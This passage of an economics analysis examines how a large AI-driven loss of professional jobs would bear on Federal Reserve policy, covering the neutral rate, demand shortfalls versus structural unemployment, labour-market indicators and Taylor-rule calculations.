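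Lane (2026), the ECB's chief economist, makes this the central question for the early years in *AI and monetary policy*, a speech for a conference in Rome in July. He finds it most plausible that households will learn about the gains as they happen and adjust their spending slowly. Early inflation would then be much weaker than in the textbook case, in which households know that the gains are permanent and spend accordingly. He considers that case unrealistic because people get used to a way of living and change it slowly, and because they are very uncertain about what AI will do to their own income.

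Lane adds that the effect on spending depends on who gets the income. If AI makes workers more productive, their pay can rise with output. If it mostly makes capital more productive, the gains go to owners, and greater inequality may limit growth in total spending. In either case, the investment needed to run AI and the electricity it uses push prices up.

An earlier BIS model produced the same division. In 2024, Gambacorta, Iñaki Aldasoro, Sebastian Doerr and Daniel Rees modelled AI as a permanent rise in productivity that was larger in industries more exposed to it. Output rose in both the short and the long run. Inflation rose immediately if households and firms anticipated the gains. If they did not, AI lowered inflation at first, and moderate inflation followed once demand caught up. The model includes productivity gains but not job losses, so its optimistic households are a poor guide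 to how people would behave in a year when 5 million lose their salaries.

A newer Chicago Fed model, which underlies a speech by the bank's president, Austan Goolsbee, separates the effects further by whether households expect the productivity growth. Expected growth raises the neutral rate because it gives households a reason to spend early, while unexpected growth leaves the rate unchanged. In both cases, costs and inflation fall once the gains arrive. *Productivity Growth and the Challenge of Real-Time Policymaking* (Williams, 2026), a speech by the New York Fed's president, gives a reason to think the outcome will be closer to the unexpected case. People take time to recognise that productivity growth has shifted, so at first they treat the change as a temporary gain.

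Households can also spend future gains without anticipating them. Aldasoro and colleagues point out that investors may anticipate the boom and bid up share prices, which leads shareholders to spend more. In the illustrative shock, shareholders would be spending future profits early while professionals, including those still in work, cut back to prepare for a loss of income. Whether consumer prices rose or fell would depend on which group changed its spending more.

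### The forces on the neutral rate

Lane defines the neutral rate as the real interest rate at which people want to save as much as firms and households want to invest. AI could increase both investment, which raises the neutral rate, and saving, which lowers it.

In the standard model, expected growth raises the neutral rate by a simple formula:

$$r^* = \rho + \sigma g$$

Here $g$ is how fast people expect their spending to grow, ρ measures how much they prefer spending now to spending later, and σ is the same as in the spending equation. People who expect to be better off next year want to spend some of the extra income today, so it takes a higher interest rate to get them to wait. With σ at 1, an extra half point of growth a year would raise the neutral rate from 1.1% to 1.6%.

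Investment works in the same direction. In *New technology, old questions*, a speech on 13 November, Jefferson (2026) argued that permanently faster productivity growth could make firms want to invest more and so raise their demand for funds. Interest rates could then be higher over time, even if inflation declined. The case for cutting rates because of AI therefore holds only if AI lowers inflation by enough to outweigh any rise in the neutral rate.

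How long the neutral rate would stay higher depends on the kind of growth AI brings. In one case Lane describes, firms adopt AI along an S-shaped curve, which raises the level of productivity but not its long-run growth rate. The neutral rate would rise for a time and then fall back. If AI also speeds up invention, growth could stay faster permanently, and the neutral rate could stay higher.

Uncertainty reduces the effect of faster growth on the neutral rate. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) worked backwards from AI companies' investment plans to the growth that would justify them, and arrived at expected long-term growth of about 7% a year, with substantial risk. By the formula above, growth that fast would raise the neutral rate by several points. In their model, the safe interest rate rises by only about half a point, because nervous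 investors accept a lower return on safe assets.

Professionals who feared for their jobs would push in the same direction by saving more. After the illustrative shock, about 25 million people in the exposed occupations would still be working, earning around $3 trillion a year in total. If they saved an extra 5% of their pay as a precaution, they would spend $150 billion less. With the multiplier of 1.5, that comes to 0.7% of GDP, which is 50% more than the shortfall from the layoffs themselves. Nobody knows whether 5% is the right figure, but even a small change in the behaviour of people who still had jobs would matter a great deal.

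Moving income from workers to owners lowers the neutral rate as well, because owners save more of it. Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, calculate the share of their gains that owners would have to spend to make up for what displaced workers no longer do:

$$\frac{\lambda(1-\eta)\,w}{w-c}$$

In this formula $w$ is the worker's wage, $c$ is the cost of the AI that replaces them, and η is the share of the lost income that the worker recovers. λ is the share of that income they would have spent, and is unrelated to the λ in the inflation equation. With a wage of $120,000, AI that costs $60,000, a fifth of the income recovered and a λ of 0.6, owners would have to spend 96% of what they gained to keep total spending from falling. If the AI cost $70,000, they would have to spend about 115%, which is impossible without drawing on savings. More expensive AI is worse for spending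 in this model because the worker loses the same salary but the owner gains less.

The formula gives a much higher number than the earlier calculation, where owners needed to spend nearly half, because it leaves out what AI suppliers spend. The effect on the neutral rate depends on whether suppliers put their revenue into new data centres. While they do, they are borrowing and spending other people's savings.

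The earlier arithmetic for a one-year fall in spending gives a rough size for these effects. With σ at 1, a 1.4% shortfall in spending lowers the real interest rate that keeps spending in balance from 1.1% to −0.3%. Extra saving by people who keep their jobs lowers it further, to about −1.0%. If AI investment were still adding a point of GDP to spending, the rate would be back near zero. These are rates for a single bad year, and the neutral rate a decade later could be very different. The changes would all be larger if households responded less to interest rates than σ = 1 implies.

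### The BIS simulation of four futures

The most complete attempt to combine these forces is a simulation by the BIS economist Phurichai Rungcharoenkitkul, published in the BIS annual report. Most models of very advanced AI calculate only how much the economy could produce and assume that customers will buy it. Rungcharoenkitkul's model has two types of household, workers and capital owners, and workers spend more of each extra dollar than owners do. AI can take over a growing share of the many tasks that make up production. Firms pay to automate another task only if they expect enough future profit to cover the cost.

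That last condition leads to a result absent from the other models. As automation moves income from workers to owners, displaced workers buy less, so firms foresee a smaller market for future inventions. At some point the next invention isn't worth paying for, and productivity growth slows even though the technology could have gone further. BIS calls this a demand bottleneck.

Rungcharoenkitkul set the model's starting point to match current data, including labour's share of income and estimates of the neutral rate. He then varied how many tasks AI could automate and how much innovation depended on consumer demand, which gave four scenarios:

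| Scenario | Output growth | Labour's share of income | Neutral rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Stays at 2% a year | Falls less than in the demand bottleneck, if at all | Stays at its level before AI |
| Bounded productivity boost | Rises by a constant amount | Falls less than in the demand bottleneck, if at all | Rises |
| Transformative AI | Keeps accelerating | Falls towards zero | Rises |
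| Demand bottleneck | Rises, then drops below 2% | Falls a lot, but less than with transformative AI | Rises, then drops below its level before AI |

In all four, the neutral rate in 2040 lies between zero and about 2%. This is a narrow range for such different futures, and today's estimate of 1.1% is in the middle. Inflation pressure moves in the same direction as the neutral rate, because an unchanged policy rate becomes looser when the neutral rate rises and tighter when it falls.

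The demand bottleneck is the scenario closest to the shock considered here. In it, the neutral rate rises before it falls, and for some years the scenario would look just like a successful AI boom. BIS says the outcome depends on three things nobody can measure yet: how much AI profits rely on consumers, how quickly competition reduces AI companies' margins, and how fast chips and models become obsolete.

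The simulation is a limited guide to a crisis because it models growth over decades, and in it the loss of customers mainly reduces innovation. It wouldn't show 5 million people losing their jobs in one year, or a recession that began before firms had time to adjust their plans. It also doesn't include a stock market crash.

*Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero, 2026) covers that possibility. In his model, AI capital does the work of labour, so adding more of it reduces returns less than adding ordinary machines would. The profits go mainly to capital owners, who save a larger share as they get richer. Their savings lower the return investors require, which supports high share prices and pays for more AI. The economy can reach a much larger stock of AI capital this way, but only while investors believe it will. If they lose confidence, share prices fall, funding disappears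 and the process reverses.

According to Lane's summary, interest rates in Caballero's model are high during the investment surge, then drop sharply once capital is abundant and most income goes to high savers. A crash could bring that drop forward by years. The shift of income to high savers would lower spending on restaurants and holidays, but it would also fund the investment boom that hides this fall in spending.

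### A slump that arrives while inflation is still high

The order of these effects matters more for the Fed than their eventual sum. Suppose employers began the illustrative layoffs in January and spread them evenly over the year. By the end of June, 2.5 million professionals would be out of work, unemployment would be about 5.5%, and the shortfall would be running at about 0.7% of GDP. In July, benefits would start to run out for the people laid off first. Meanwhile, data-centre operators would still be receiving chips and power ordered under long contracts. Phone and electricity prices could keep rising, and few customers would have seen any savings from automation. Twelve-month inflation might still be above 3%.

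An early collapse in AI investment would be easier for the Fed to interpret, though more damaging. BIS compares the AI boom with the canal, railway, 1920s electrification and dot-com booms, all of which ended in a reversal of investment and a recession. Citadel Securities estimated AI investment at $650 billion. If that halved, and half of the lost orders would have gone to foreign suppliers, domestic spending would fall by about $160 billion, or $240 billion after the multiplier. That would add about 0.8% of GDP to the 1.4% shortfall. The Fed would see demand, chip prices and share prices falling together, so it would have little reason to hesitate before cutting rates.

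Central banks often tolerate a temporary rise in energy prices because higher interest rates can't produce more oil. That usual advice is less helpful while the AI construction boom is still running, because the boom adds demand, which higher rates are supposed to restrain. But companies racing to dominate AI may keep building at almost any plausible interest rate, in which case most of the restraint would fall on housing and other consumer borrowing. Some of those borrowers would be the people losing their salaries. Higher rates could also add to the layoffs. Lane warns that AI gives firms a substitute for workers and could lead them to shed more labour in a recession.

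Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, model a slump of this kind, in which automation raises potential output but takes income from workers who spend most of what they earn. They find that looser monetary policy can turn the slump into a boom. In the short run, though, AI means the central bank has to accept more inflation for each job it saves. It might be able to do that for a year or two if inflation were at 2%, but the Fed would be starting from 3.8%, after more than five years above its target.

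## Telling a shortage of spending from structural unemployment

Accepting more inflation to save jobs makes sense only if lower interest rates would save them. That depends on whether people are out of work because spending is too low or because employers no longer need their skills. Fed officials have been arguing about this since early 2026, although no large loss of professional jobs has happened yet.

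### What Fed officials expect

The case against relying on rate cuts comes mainly from Lisa Cook, a Fed governor. *Opening remarks for the "AI and productivity across the economy" panel* (Cook, 2026) describes an economy in which AI keeps raising productivity and growth stays strong while many people lose their jobs. The rise in unemployment "may not indicate increased slack", because u\* would have risen too and the output gap would still be about zero. A rate cut would then push spending above what the economy could produce, so the Fed would have to choose between unemployment and inflation.

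Cook thought that education and workforce policies might work better because governments can aim them at the people affected. In September she reasoned the same way about prices, calling the Fed's tools "too blunt to target narrow sectors", in this case the makers of chips and computers (Irwin, 2026, *Fed's Cook warns AI's inflationary pressure to continue in the near-term*).

Her fellow governor Michael Barr had made a similar argument a week before her speech, in *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* (2026). He described a "jobless boom" in which AI agents displace a range of professional and service workers, layoffs soar and a large share of the population becomes almost unemployable. Unemployment would then be higher even in a healthy economy, and monetary policy couldn't change that. But Barr also warned that officials might not be able to tell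 at the time whether a change was structural or cyclical, and that structural change could affect only some parts of the labour market. He thought the evidence so far fitted gradual adoption of AI better than a jobless boom, and he expected any disruption to be painful but fairly short.

Christopher Waller, another governor, doubts that the threat is so large. "I'm not a doom and gloomer," he told a Boston Fed conference in February, as Derby reported for Reuters. In *Cook Says Fed May Not Be Able to Counter AI-Driven Job Loss*, Curran (2026) reports that he called Citrini Research's scenario overstated. Yardeni Research (2026) summarises his historical argument that the US capital stock has grown sevenfold since 1950 while unemployment has not changed. This is good evidence about decades but weaker evidence about a single year, because most earlier machines spread slowly enough for young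 people to choose other careers. Waller has also passed on warnings from chief executives that AI will lead to significant job cuts, according to the financial news service Newsquawk, and he thought demand for labour was falling more than supply. If he is right about demand, some of the weakness in hiring is slack, which rate cuts can reduce.

In San Francisco on 16 November, Kevin Warsh set out three possibilities for AI, which he called "illustrative scenarios, not forecasts". Inquisitr's *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh maps 3 AI scenarios, including job losses* (2026) describes them. In the best case, workers and owners both gain, and the economy grows faster than its long-run average with nearly full employment. In the second, growth is just as strong, but automation and labour-market frictions push unemployment above the level consistent with full employment. In the third, AI disappoints, share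 prices fall and the economy slows, then recovers without the productivity gains.

Only the last of these is plainly a shortage of spending. The unhappy boom is ambiguous. Unemployment above its full-employment level is slack by definition, but frictions in the labour market could also raise that level. *Fed task force weighs AI's effects on jobs and interest rates* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Warsh's task force on productivity and jobs has yet to settle whether workers, customers or owners will receive the gains from AI. Its recommendations are due by the end of the year. Whether the illustrative shock causes a shortage of spending depends on how those gains are divided.

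Cook's argument is sound if AI is producing a productivity boom and people are buying what the boom makes possible, but both conditions are hard to check. Cook said after her speech that AI's effect might take five to ten years to show up in economy-wide productivity statistics, Curran reports. Productivity has grown quickly for several years, but the presidents of the Boston and Richmond Feds, Susan Collins and Tom Barkin, said in February that AI was not the main cause, according to the Boston Fed's *Fed presidents* (2026). In November Warsh still thought that productivity growth had not "broken out definitively". Strong output growth also doesn't prove that people are spending enough, because potential output may be growing faster.

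### How lost pay can cut spending by more than supply

A supply shock can cause a shortage of spending. Guerrieri, Lorenzoni and colleagues (2022), in *Macroeconomic Implications of COVID-19*, explained how this could happen in the pandemic, when governments closed restaurants, theatres and much of the travel industry. They call a supply shock "Keynesian" if it reduces spending in the rest of the economy so much that output falls below even its reduced potential.

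Suppose an economy produces 100, of which 40 comes from a sector that has to close and 60 from a sector that stays open. Everyone used to divide their spending between the two in those proportions. The closed sector's workers lose their income of 40, of which they used to spend 24 in the open sector. The open sector's workers still earn 60, of which they used to spend 24 in the closed sector. If the displaced workers stop spending altogether, the open sector can sell all 60 only if its own workers redirect their full 24 to it. If they redirect 12 and save the rest, it sells 48. Supply has fallen by 40 and spending by 52, so the open sector starts to lay people off as well.

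In this example, the open sector's workers can redirect to their own sector the money they can no longer spend on restaurants and travel. Spending falls short if the share they redirect is smaller than the share by which displaced workers cut their purchases from the open sector. If the displaced cut those purchases by 60%, the other workers have to redirect at least 60% to prevent a shortage. A shortage is therefore more likely if the displaced have a high MPC, if people don't see one sector's products as a good replacement for another's, or if people are willing to delay spending.

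Guerrieri and colleagues express the last two conditions in one inequality, for the case where people can insure themselves fully against losing income:

$$\frac{1}{\sigma} > \varepsilon$$

Here ε measures how readily people shift spending between sectors when relative prices change, and 1/σ, with σ from the spending equation, measures how readily they shift it between years. When people can't insure themselves or borrow, a shortage of spending can arise even if the inequality fails, because displaced workers have to cut back regardless of their preferences.

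A supply shock is Keynesian if it reduces demand by more than supply. Guerrieri and colleagues proved that this never happens in an economy with a single sector, even if some people can't borrow. If every business lost 40% of its output, income and supply would fall together. If instead 40% of businesses lost all their output, the others would have the same capacity but fewer customers. The standard equations have only one sector, so a Fed official who relied on them alone would miss this effect.

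However, AI differs from a lockdown because the work still gets done. Workers lose income as in the pandemic model, but the substitution effect goes the other way. Under the inequality, people who can't go to restaurants also want less of other things. By the same logic, people who can get cheap legal advice or software want more of other things, which adds to spending. Automation would therefore cause a shortage of spending less easily than the pandemic model implies.

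*The AI Layoff Trap* comes closer because its basic model holds output fixed and changes only who gets the income. Each firm keeps all the savings from its own layoffs, while the lost sales are spread across every firm in the sector. So firms automate more than is good for them as a group, and spending falls in proportion to the average rate of automation. Firms in the model cut prices until they sell everything, so the shortage of spending shows up as lower prices and profits. Real firms change prices more slowly and would also cut production and jobs.

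The pandemic research also gives a reason to act early if there is a shortage of spending. Firm closures and job losses amplify the original shock, and Guerrieri and colleagues find that rate cuts can have unusually large effects by preventing closures, as long as the policy rate is not already near zero. For example, a restaurant next to an office park that shrank might have a sound business in two years if it survived the first year.

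### Why both diagnoses can be right

The pandemic showed that a country can have structural unemployment and unemployment due to weak spending at the same time, though most of the debate treats unemployment as one or the other. Baqaee and Farhi's *Supply and Demand in Disaggregated Keynesian Economies* models an economy with many sectors, in which some labour markets are tight while others are slack. Falling supply in one sector raises inflation and falling demand lowers it, but either can cause unemployment that higher spending would prevent.

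The illustrative shock would probably cause both kinds of unemployment. Of the 3 percentage points it adds to the unemployment rate, only about 0.7, or 1.2 million people, come from the spending shortfall. Rate cuts that closed the shortfall would lower unemployment from 7% to around 6.3%. Many of the jobs saved would be in restaurants, shops and construction, where displaced professionals would have cut their spending.

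If the remaining unemployment above 4.2% were all structural, the Fed would have to push output about 4% above potential to remove it with more spending. By the usual rule of thumb, that would add 0.4 to 0.8 points to inflation every year. Cook's warning applies to this part of the unemployment but not to the 1.2 million.

How much of the unemployment is structural depends on how easily displaced professionals could find other work. A labour market absorbs job losses well if people can move from shrinking occupations to similar ones that are growing. According to *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies* (2025), AI tends to affect similar occupations at the same time, so a financial analyst considering retraining as an accountant may find that AI has reduced the demand for accountants too. The paper estimates that this limits how much of an AI shock the labour market can absorb, and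 that pay differences widen.

Stronger spending might reduce unemployment even when the economy is changing structurally. *Automation and occupational mobility* (2019) models workers moving through a network of related occupations. After an automation shock, unemployment and long-term unemployment were lower when demand rose by 5% and higher when it fell by 5%. The change in demand also considerably affected occupations that machines were unlikely to take over. Employers who are short of staff are more willing to train people, so some unemployment that looks structural in a slump might disappear in a boom. But the model leaves out inflation, so it can't show how far the Fed could raise demand without causing too much of it.

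### Indicators that would separate them

The unemployment rate alone would help little because it rises in both cases. The table lists seven other measures and what each would probably show in each case. "Exposed" occupations are those whose work AI can do.

| Indicator | If spending is too low | If the unemployment is structural | How soon it is useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vacancies against unemployment | Vacancies fall in most industries | Vacancies hold up outside exposed occupations | Official figures about a month late; private counts of online postings sooner |
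| Pay inside and outside exposed occupations | Growth slows in both | Growth slows inside and holds up outside | Slow, because many employers set pay once a year |
| Unit labour costs (pay per unit of output) | May rise at first while firms keep idle staff, then slow | Fall where firms automate and keep rising elsewhere | Quarterly, with revisions |
| Length of joblessness | Rises for people from most occupations | Rises mostly for professionals | Six months or more after layoffs |
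| Weekly hours | Employers shorten them widely | Steady for people who keep their jobs | Within about a week of the month's end |
| Prices of services AI can't provide, such as meals out | Rise more slowly | Keep rising | Monthly, but prices may take a year to respond |
| Saving by households and firms | Rises | Changes little | Monthly for households, with large revisions |

Weekly hours would be the best early indicator, because employers whose sales drop often cut shifts and overtime before they lay anyone off. Vacancies would respond nearly as quickly. Waller has said he watches the vacancy rate and would find it unusual if it kept falling without unemployment rising.

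Vacancies become more informative when combined with how quickly people find work. A standard equation relates the two:

$$f = A\left(\frac{v}{u}\right)^{\alpha}$$

The share of unemployed people who find work in a month is $f = A(v/u)^α$, where $v$ is the number of vacancies, $u$ is the number of unemployed people, and $A$ measures how well the openings suit the people looking. Suppose α is 0.4, which is within the usual range of estimates. If vacancies per unemployed person fall from 1 to 0.6, weak hiring alone should reduce $f$ by 18%. If $f$ falls by 35% instead, $A$ must have fallen by about 20%, which is evidence of a structural problem. When 1.2% of workers lose their jobs each month and 28.8% of the unemployed find one, unemployment settles at 4%. A 20% fall in $A$ would raise that to about 5%, which gives the Fed a rough estimate of the change in u\*.

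Money and Banking's *Productivity and Employment*, a commentary on what Warsh's task force should do, recommends using worker flows like these because officials can observe them, whereas they have to infer u\* from past trends. AI could distort this measure too. Lenzu notes that AI makes it easier to send applications, so employers may receive many more for each opening and spend more on screening. Hiring would slow and $A$ would fall, even if the applicants had the right skills.

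Pay data need similar care, because displaced professionals who took office or driving jobs would hold down pay there, which would look like weak spending across the economy. It's better to watch pay in occupations they can't easily enter, such as nursing. Electricians' pay is a poor guide while data-centre builders are competing to hire them.

Firms' costs would be the most direct evidence of whether the central bank had room to cut rates. Lenzu argues that AI makes it more important for central banks to watch firms' costs and pricing. The usual statistic, unit labour costs, leaves out materials, equipment and other inputs. When the company in the earlier example replaced $1 billion of analysts with $300 million of AI services, its labour costs fell by $1 billion but its total costs fell by only $700 million. Unit labour costs would therefore exaggerate how much AI was lowering inflation,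 and the error would grow if computing or electricity became more expensive. Adopting AI could also raise costs at first, because reorganising a business can lower its productivity before raising it.

### Savings would make the first months misleading

Professionals who lose their jobs can keep spending from severance pay and savings, so a spending shortage may not appear for months. Suppose layoffs in the illustrative shock began in January and continued evenly through the year, and each household kept spending as before for six months after its layoff, then cut back by $57,600 a year (60% of its $96,000 net loss). At the end of June, 2.5 million professionals would be out of work, but spending would not have fallen. The earlier estimate of a 0.7% shortfall at that date was based on people cutting back as soon as their pay stopped. Here the shortfall would reach 0.7% of GDP only at the end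 of December, and the full 1.4% the following June.

So through the first summer, growth would be healthy, unemployment would be rising, and prices would show no sign of weak demand, which is the combination Cook described. An official who waited for services inflation to fall would conclude that the unemployment was structural and hold rates, just before spending dropped. In reality, bank-account data on unemployed Americans show that people cut back a little at once, so there would be a faint sign of weak demand from the start.

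The saving rate would mislead in the same way. In June the displaced households would be losing income at a rate of $240 billion a year and replacing it from savings. This would lower the national household saving rate by about one percentage point, a fall that normally suggests confident consumers. The rate would rise later, when the savings ran out and people who still had jobs became cautious. Household saving excludes the profits that companies keep, so the Fed would have to look at those too.

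Weekly unemployment insurance claims would arrive much sooner. They can't distinguish the two diagnoses, but together with salary and bank-balance data they would show how much spending was likely to disappear when the buffers ran out. The Fed could then act on the expected shortfall before it appeared.

### The cost of getting it wrong

US policymakers have treated too much unemployment as slack before. In the early 1970s, officials generally regarded unemployment of about 4% as full employment, while later estimates put the natural rate near 6%. Growth in potential output had also slowed without anyone noticing. The economist Athanasios Orphanides argued in 1999 that this misjudgement was the main underlying cause of the decade's inflation, because policymakers eased to remove slack that didn't exist. Consumer price inflation passed 12% in 1974 and 14% in 1980. To bring inflation down,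 the Fed raised its policy rate to nearly 20%, and unemployment reached 10.8% in late 1982.

Better statistics have not solved the problem. Money and Banking compared estimates of the US output gap made at the time with current estimates for 111 quarters since 1993. The average difference was 1.2 percentage points, almost as large as the 1.4% shortfall in the illustrative shock. In 21 quarters the original estimate had the wrong sign. Every estimate from 2002 to 2014 showed more slack than economists now think there was, by 1.5 points on average. A structural change such as AI would probably make the errors worse because the usual methods of estimating the gap extend past trends.

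The opposite mistake is to raise rates, or refuse to cut them, when the economy has room to grow. The Fed avoided it in September 1996. Unemployment was 5.2%, below most estimates of the natural rate, and several FOMC members wanted to raise rates before inflation picked up. The chairman, Alan Greenspan, persuaded the committee to wait. Profits were rising even though companies were paying more for labour and hardly raising prices, so he inferred that productivity was growing faster than the official figures showed. The Fed raised rates by only a quarter point over the next two years. By the end of 1999 unemployment was 4%, and inflation had mostly stayed below 2%.

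Greenspan's method was close to what Lenzu recommends, since he looked at costs and margins when he didn't trust the estimate of potential output. But his decision was easier, because he only had to leave rates alone while unemployment was falling and inflation was near 2%. In the illustrative shock, the Fed would have to cut rates with inflation still above 3%. Cook has also questioned the usual advice to ignore inflation caused by supply problems. *Fed's Cook sees AI inflationary push as a top 2027 risk* (Saphir, 2026) reports her view that supply shocks have become more frequent and their effects surprisingly persistent.

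The two mistakes would hurt different people and at different speeds. If the Fed treated all of the extra unemployment as a spending problem and kept cutting interest rates until unemployment returned to 4.2%, inflation would rise by the 0.4 to 0.8 points a year estimated above. The Fed could reverse course after a year or two, but people might by then expect higher inflation, and lowering inflation again would put people out of work. If the Fed treated all of the extra unemployment as structural, about 1.2 million people would be out of work unnecessarily and the country would lose around $430 billion of output a year. Some of that damage would be permanent because, as Davis and von Wachter found, people laid off in a weak labour market lose much more in later earnings.

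These estimates support cutting rates enough to offset the expected loss of spending, and accepting unemployment above its old level for a time. If hours and vacancies then fell in parts of the economy well outside the exposed occupations, the Fed would have grounds to cut further. If pay and prices there rose faster, it would have to stop cutting, even with 6% of the workforce unemployed.

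## Setting the interest rate with a policy rule

If the FOMC decides to cut rates by enough to offset the lost spending, it still has to choose a number. Economists usually start from a policy rule, a formula that calculates a policy rate from inflation and economic slack. John Taylor of Stanford University published the best-known one in 1993, after finding that it came close to the Fed's decisions over the previous six years. Fed officials now consult several versions of it when they set rates, though none is binding.

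### The formulas

The Federal Reserve's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) gives Taylor's rule in this form:

$$R = r^* + \pi + 0.5\,(\pi - 2) + (u^* - u)$$

The balanced-approach rule is the same except that it doubles the weight on unemployment:

$$R = r^* + \pi + 0.5\,(\pi - 2) + 2\,(u^* - u)$$

$R$ is the policy rate, $\pi$ is inflation over the past year and $u$ is the unemployment rate, all in percent. The neutral rate plus inflation, $r^* + \pi$, is the policy rate that would neither stimulate nor restrain spending. The term $0.5(\pi - 2)$ adds half a point for each point of inflation above the target, so one more point of inflation raises the policy rate by 1.5 points in all. An increase of less than one point would let the real rate fall, which would encourage spending when prices were rising too fast. The unemployment term lowers the policy rate when unemployment is above the natural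 rate.

Taylor's original formula used half the output gap instead of the unemployment term. The Fed's version uses unemployment because it is closer to the legal goal of maximum employment, and Okun's law converts between the two. If an extra point of unemployment goes with two points of lost output, half the output gap equals the unemployment gap, and the balanced-approach rule puts a weight of 1 on the output gap.

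The Fed uses inflation without food and energy in these formulas because it predicts future inflation better. With that figure at 3.3%, unemployment at 4.0% and the FOMC's longer-run estimates for the benchmarks, the balanced-approach rule gives 5.45%, about 1.5 points above the actual policy rate. Fedagenda's *Monetary Rules Report* explains that some economists use an inflation forecast instead, because they think policy has to act before inflation arrives. With a forecast of 2.5%, the rule gives 4.25%, the top of the range that traders expect the FOMC to set in December.

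Warsh doesn't want to follow any such formula closely. In August he said he wished economists understood the economy well enough to rely on a Taylor rule, but "our knowledge just doesn't extend that far". A rule is still useful in an unfamiliar situation because it shows how much the recommended interest rate depends on each assumption.

### What the rule gives after the illustrative shock

The table applies the balanced-approach rule to an economy with 7% unemployment, a neutral rate of 1%, and inflation of either 3.5% or 1.5%. The higher inflation rate is close to today's, and the FOMC might face the lower one if AI had already made many things cheaper.

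| Measure of slack | Policy rate with inflation at 1.5% | Policy rate with inflation at 3.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment, if the natural rate is still 4.2% | −3.35% | −0.35% |
| Unemployment, if the natural rate has risen to 6% | 0.25% | 3.25% |
| An output gap of −1.4% | 0.85% | 3.85% |

With inflation at 3.5%, for example, the neutral rate and the inflation terms add up to 1 + 3.5 + 0.75, or 5.25%. If the natural unemployment rate is still 4.2%, unemployment is 2.8 points above it, and the rule subtracts twice that gap, or 5.6 points. The result is −0.35%, so the Fed would hold its policy rate near zero and turn to other tools.

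Switching between measures of slack changes the rule's interest rate by 4.2 percentage points, more than the 3 points from a two-point change in inflation. Taylor's 1993 rule puts half as much weight on slack, so the difference falls to 2.1 points. With inflation at 3.5%, it gives an interest rate between 2.45% and 4.55%, depending on the measure of slack.

With 3.5% inflation and an output gap of −1.4%, the balanced-approach rule gives a rate of 3.85%, which is inside the Fed's present range of 3.75–4.00%. A Fed that followed the rule would therefore not cut rates after 5 million professionals had lost their jobs. The output gap lowers the rule's rate by 1.4 points, but the Fed is already well below the 5.25% the rule would give without the gap.

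That rate might be too high to close the shortfall. With σ at 1, closing all of it for a year would take a real rate of −0.4%. If people expected inflation to stay at 3.5%, the policy rate would have to be 3.1%, but the rule sets it 0.75 points higher because inflation is above target. If they expected 2%, as investors roughly do for the longer term, it would have to be 1.6%.

### Why unemployment and output disagree

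Okun's law, which the American economist Arthur Okun described in the early 1960s, holds only as long as firms behave in recessions as they usually do. Output is the number of people working multiplied by output per worker. If unemployment rises from 4% to 7% and the labour force stays the same size, employment falls by about 3.1%. In an ordinary recession with that rise in unemployment, output falls by about 6%, so output per worker falls by about 3%. This happens because employers shorten some people's hours and keep other staff they have little work for, since hiring and training replacements later would cost more.

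After the illustrative shock, employment would fall by the same 3.1% but output by only 1.4%, so output per worker would rise by about 1.8%. Employers would have laid people off because machines could do the work, and would have no reason to keep idle staff. The Federal Reserve says the unemployment gap and the output gap tend to be highly correlated, as they were in past recessions, but they would not be in this one.

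The two measures would agree if the natural rate of unemployment were 6.3%. The output gap is therefore nearly consistent with the 6% estimate in the table, and the assumption that the natural rate has not changed is the outlier.

But a break in Okun's law doesn't prove that the natural rate has risen. In 2009, American firms laid off large numbers of people while productivity jumped. Mary Daly and Bart Hobijn, economists at the San Francisco Fed, calculated in 2010 that unemployment had risen about twice as much as the law implied. Some economists thought much of that unemployment was structural. Over the next ten years, unemployment fell from 10% to 3.5%, and inflation mostly stayed below 2%. A rule based on unemployment would have served the Fed better in those years than one based on the official output gap. With AI, unlike in 2009, employers would no longer need anyone to do the work,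 but some of the people they laid off might still find jobs elsewhere if spending were strong.

Estimates of the output gap can also mislead officials in the other direction. In an earlier example, AI raised potential output from 100 to 105 while spending rose to 102, which left a gap of about −3%. Officials who assumed that potential output was still growing by 2% a year would put it at 102 and see no gap. With inflation at 3.5%, the rule would then give an interest rate of 5.25%, compared with about 2.4% using the true gap.

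### Whether productivity makes room for lower rates

If the neutral rate were 2% instead of 1%, every figure in the table would be one percentage point higher, and the last row would be 1.85% and 4.85%. The neutral rate in the formula should be the longer-run rate. The rate that balances spending in the year of the shock is much lower, around −0.3% to −1.0%, because of the same shortfall that is already in the slack term, so using it would count the shortfall twice.

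Lasting mistakes about the benchmarks eventually change inflation. Suppose the neutral rate is really 2% and the FOMC keeps using 1%. Its policy rate would start out a point too low, and inflation would rise until it reached 4%, where the $0.5(\pi - 2)$ term adds the missing point. A mistake about the natural rate of unemployment has a larger effect because the balanced-approach rule multiplies the unemployment gap by two. If the natural rate had risen to 6.3% and officials kept using 4.2%, inflation would eventually settle at 10.4%. That would take many years, and officials would notice long before then, but it is a simplified version of what Orphanides thinks happened in the 1970s.

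The same arithmetic helps with an argument that has divided the Fed since Warsh became a candidate to lead it. In a late 2025 newspaper article, he predicted that AI would be "a significant disinflationary force", according to Axios' *Fed officials warn AI's economic costs may arrive faster than benefits* (2026). He thought this gave the Fed room to lower rates, and compared the situation to Greenspan's patience in the 1990s.

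Michael Barr said in February that the AI boom was "unlikely to be a reason for lowering policy rates", according to The Star's *Fed sees AI lifting neutral interest rate* (2026). When CNN asked him about Warsh's view, Barr said faster productivity growth could raise the neutral rate, the California television station KEYT reports. Jefferson has made the same argument.

The two positions differ over how much a productivity boom raises the neutral rate and how much it lowers inflation. Under the rule, the policy rate changes by the rise in the neutral rate minus 1.5 times the fall in inflation, so a boom justifies a cut only if inflation falls by more than two-thirds of the rise in the neutral rate. On the earlier estimates, an extra half point of growth adds about half a point to the neutral rate. If employers pass all of their savings on to customers, inflation falls by about 0.3 points,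 which lowers the policy rate by 0.45 points, so the two effects almost cancel.

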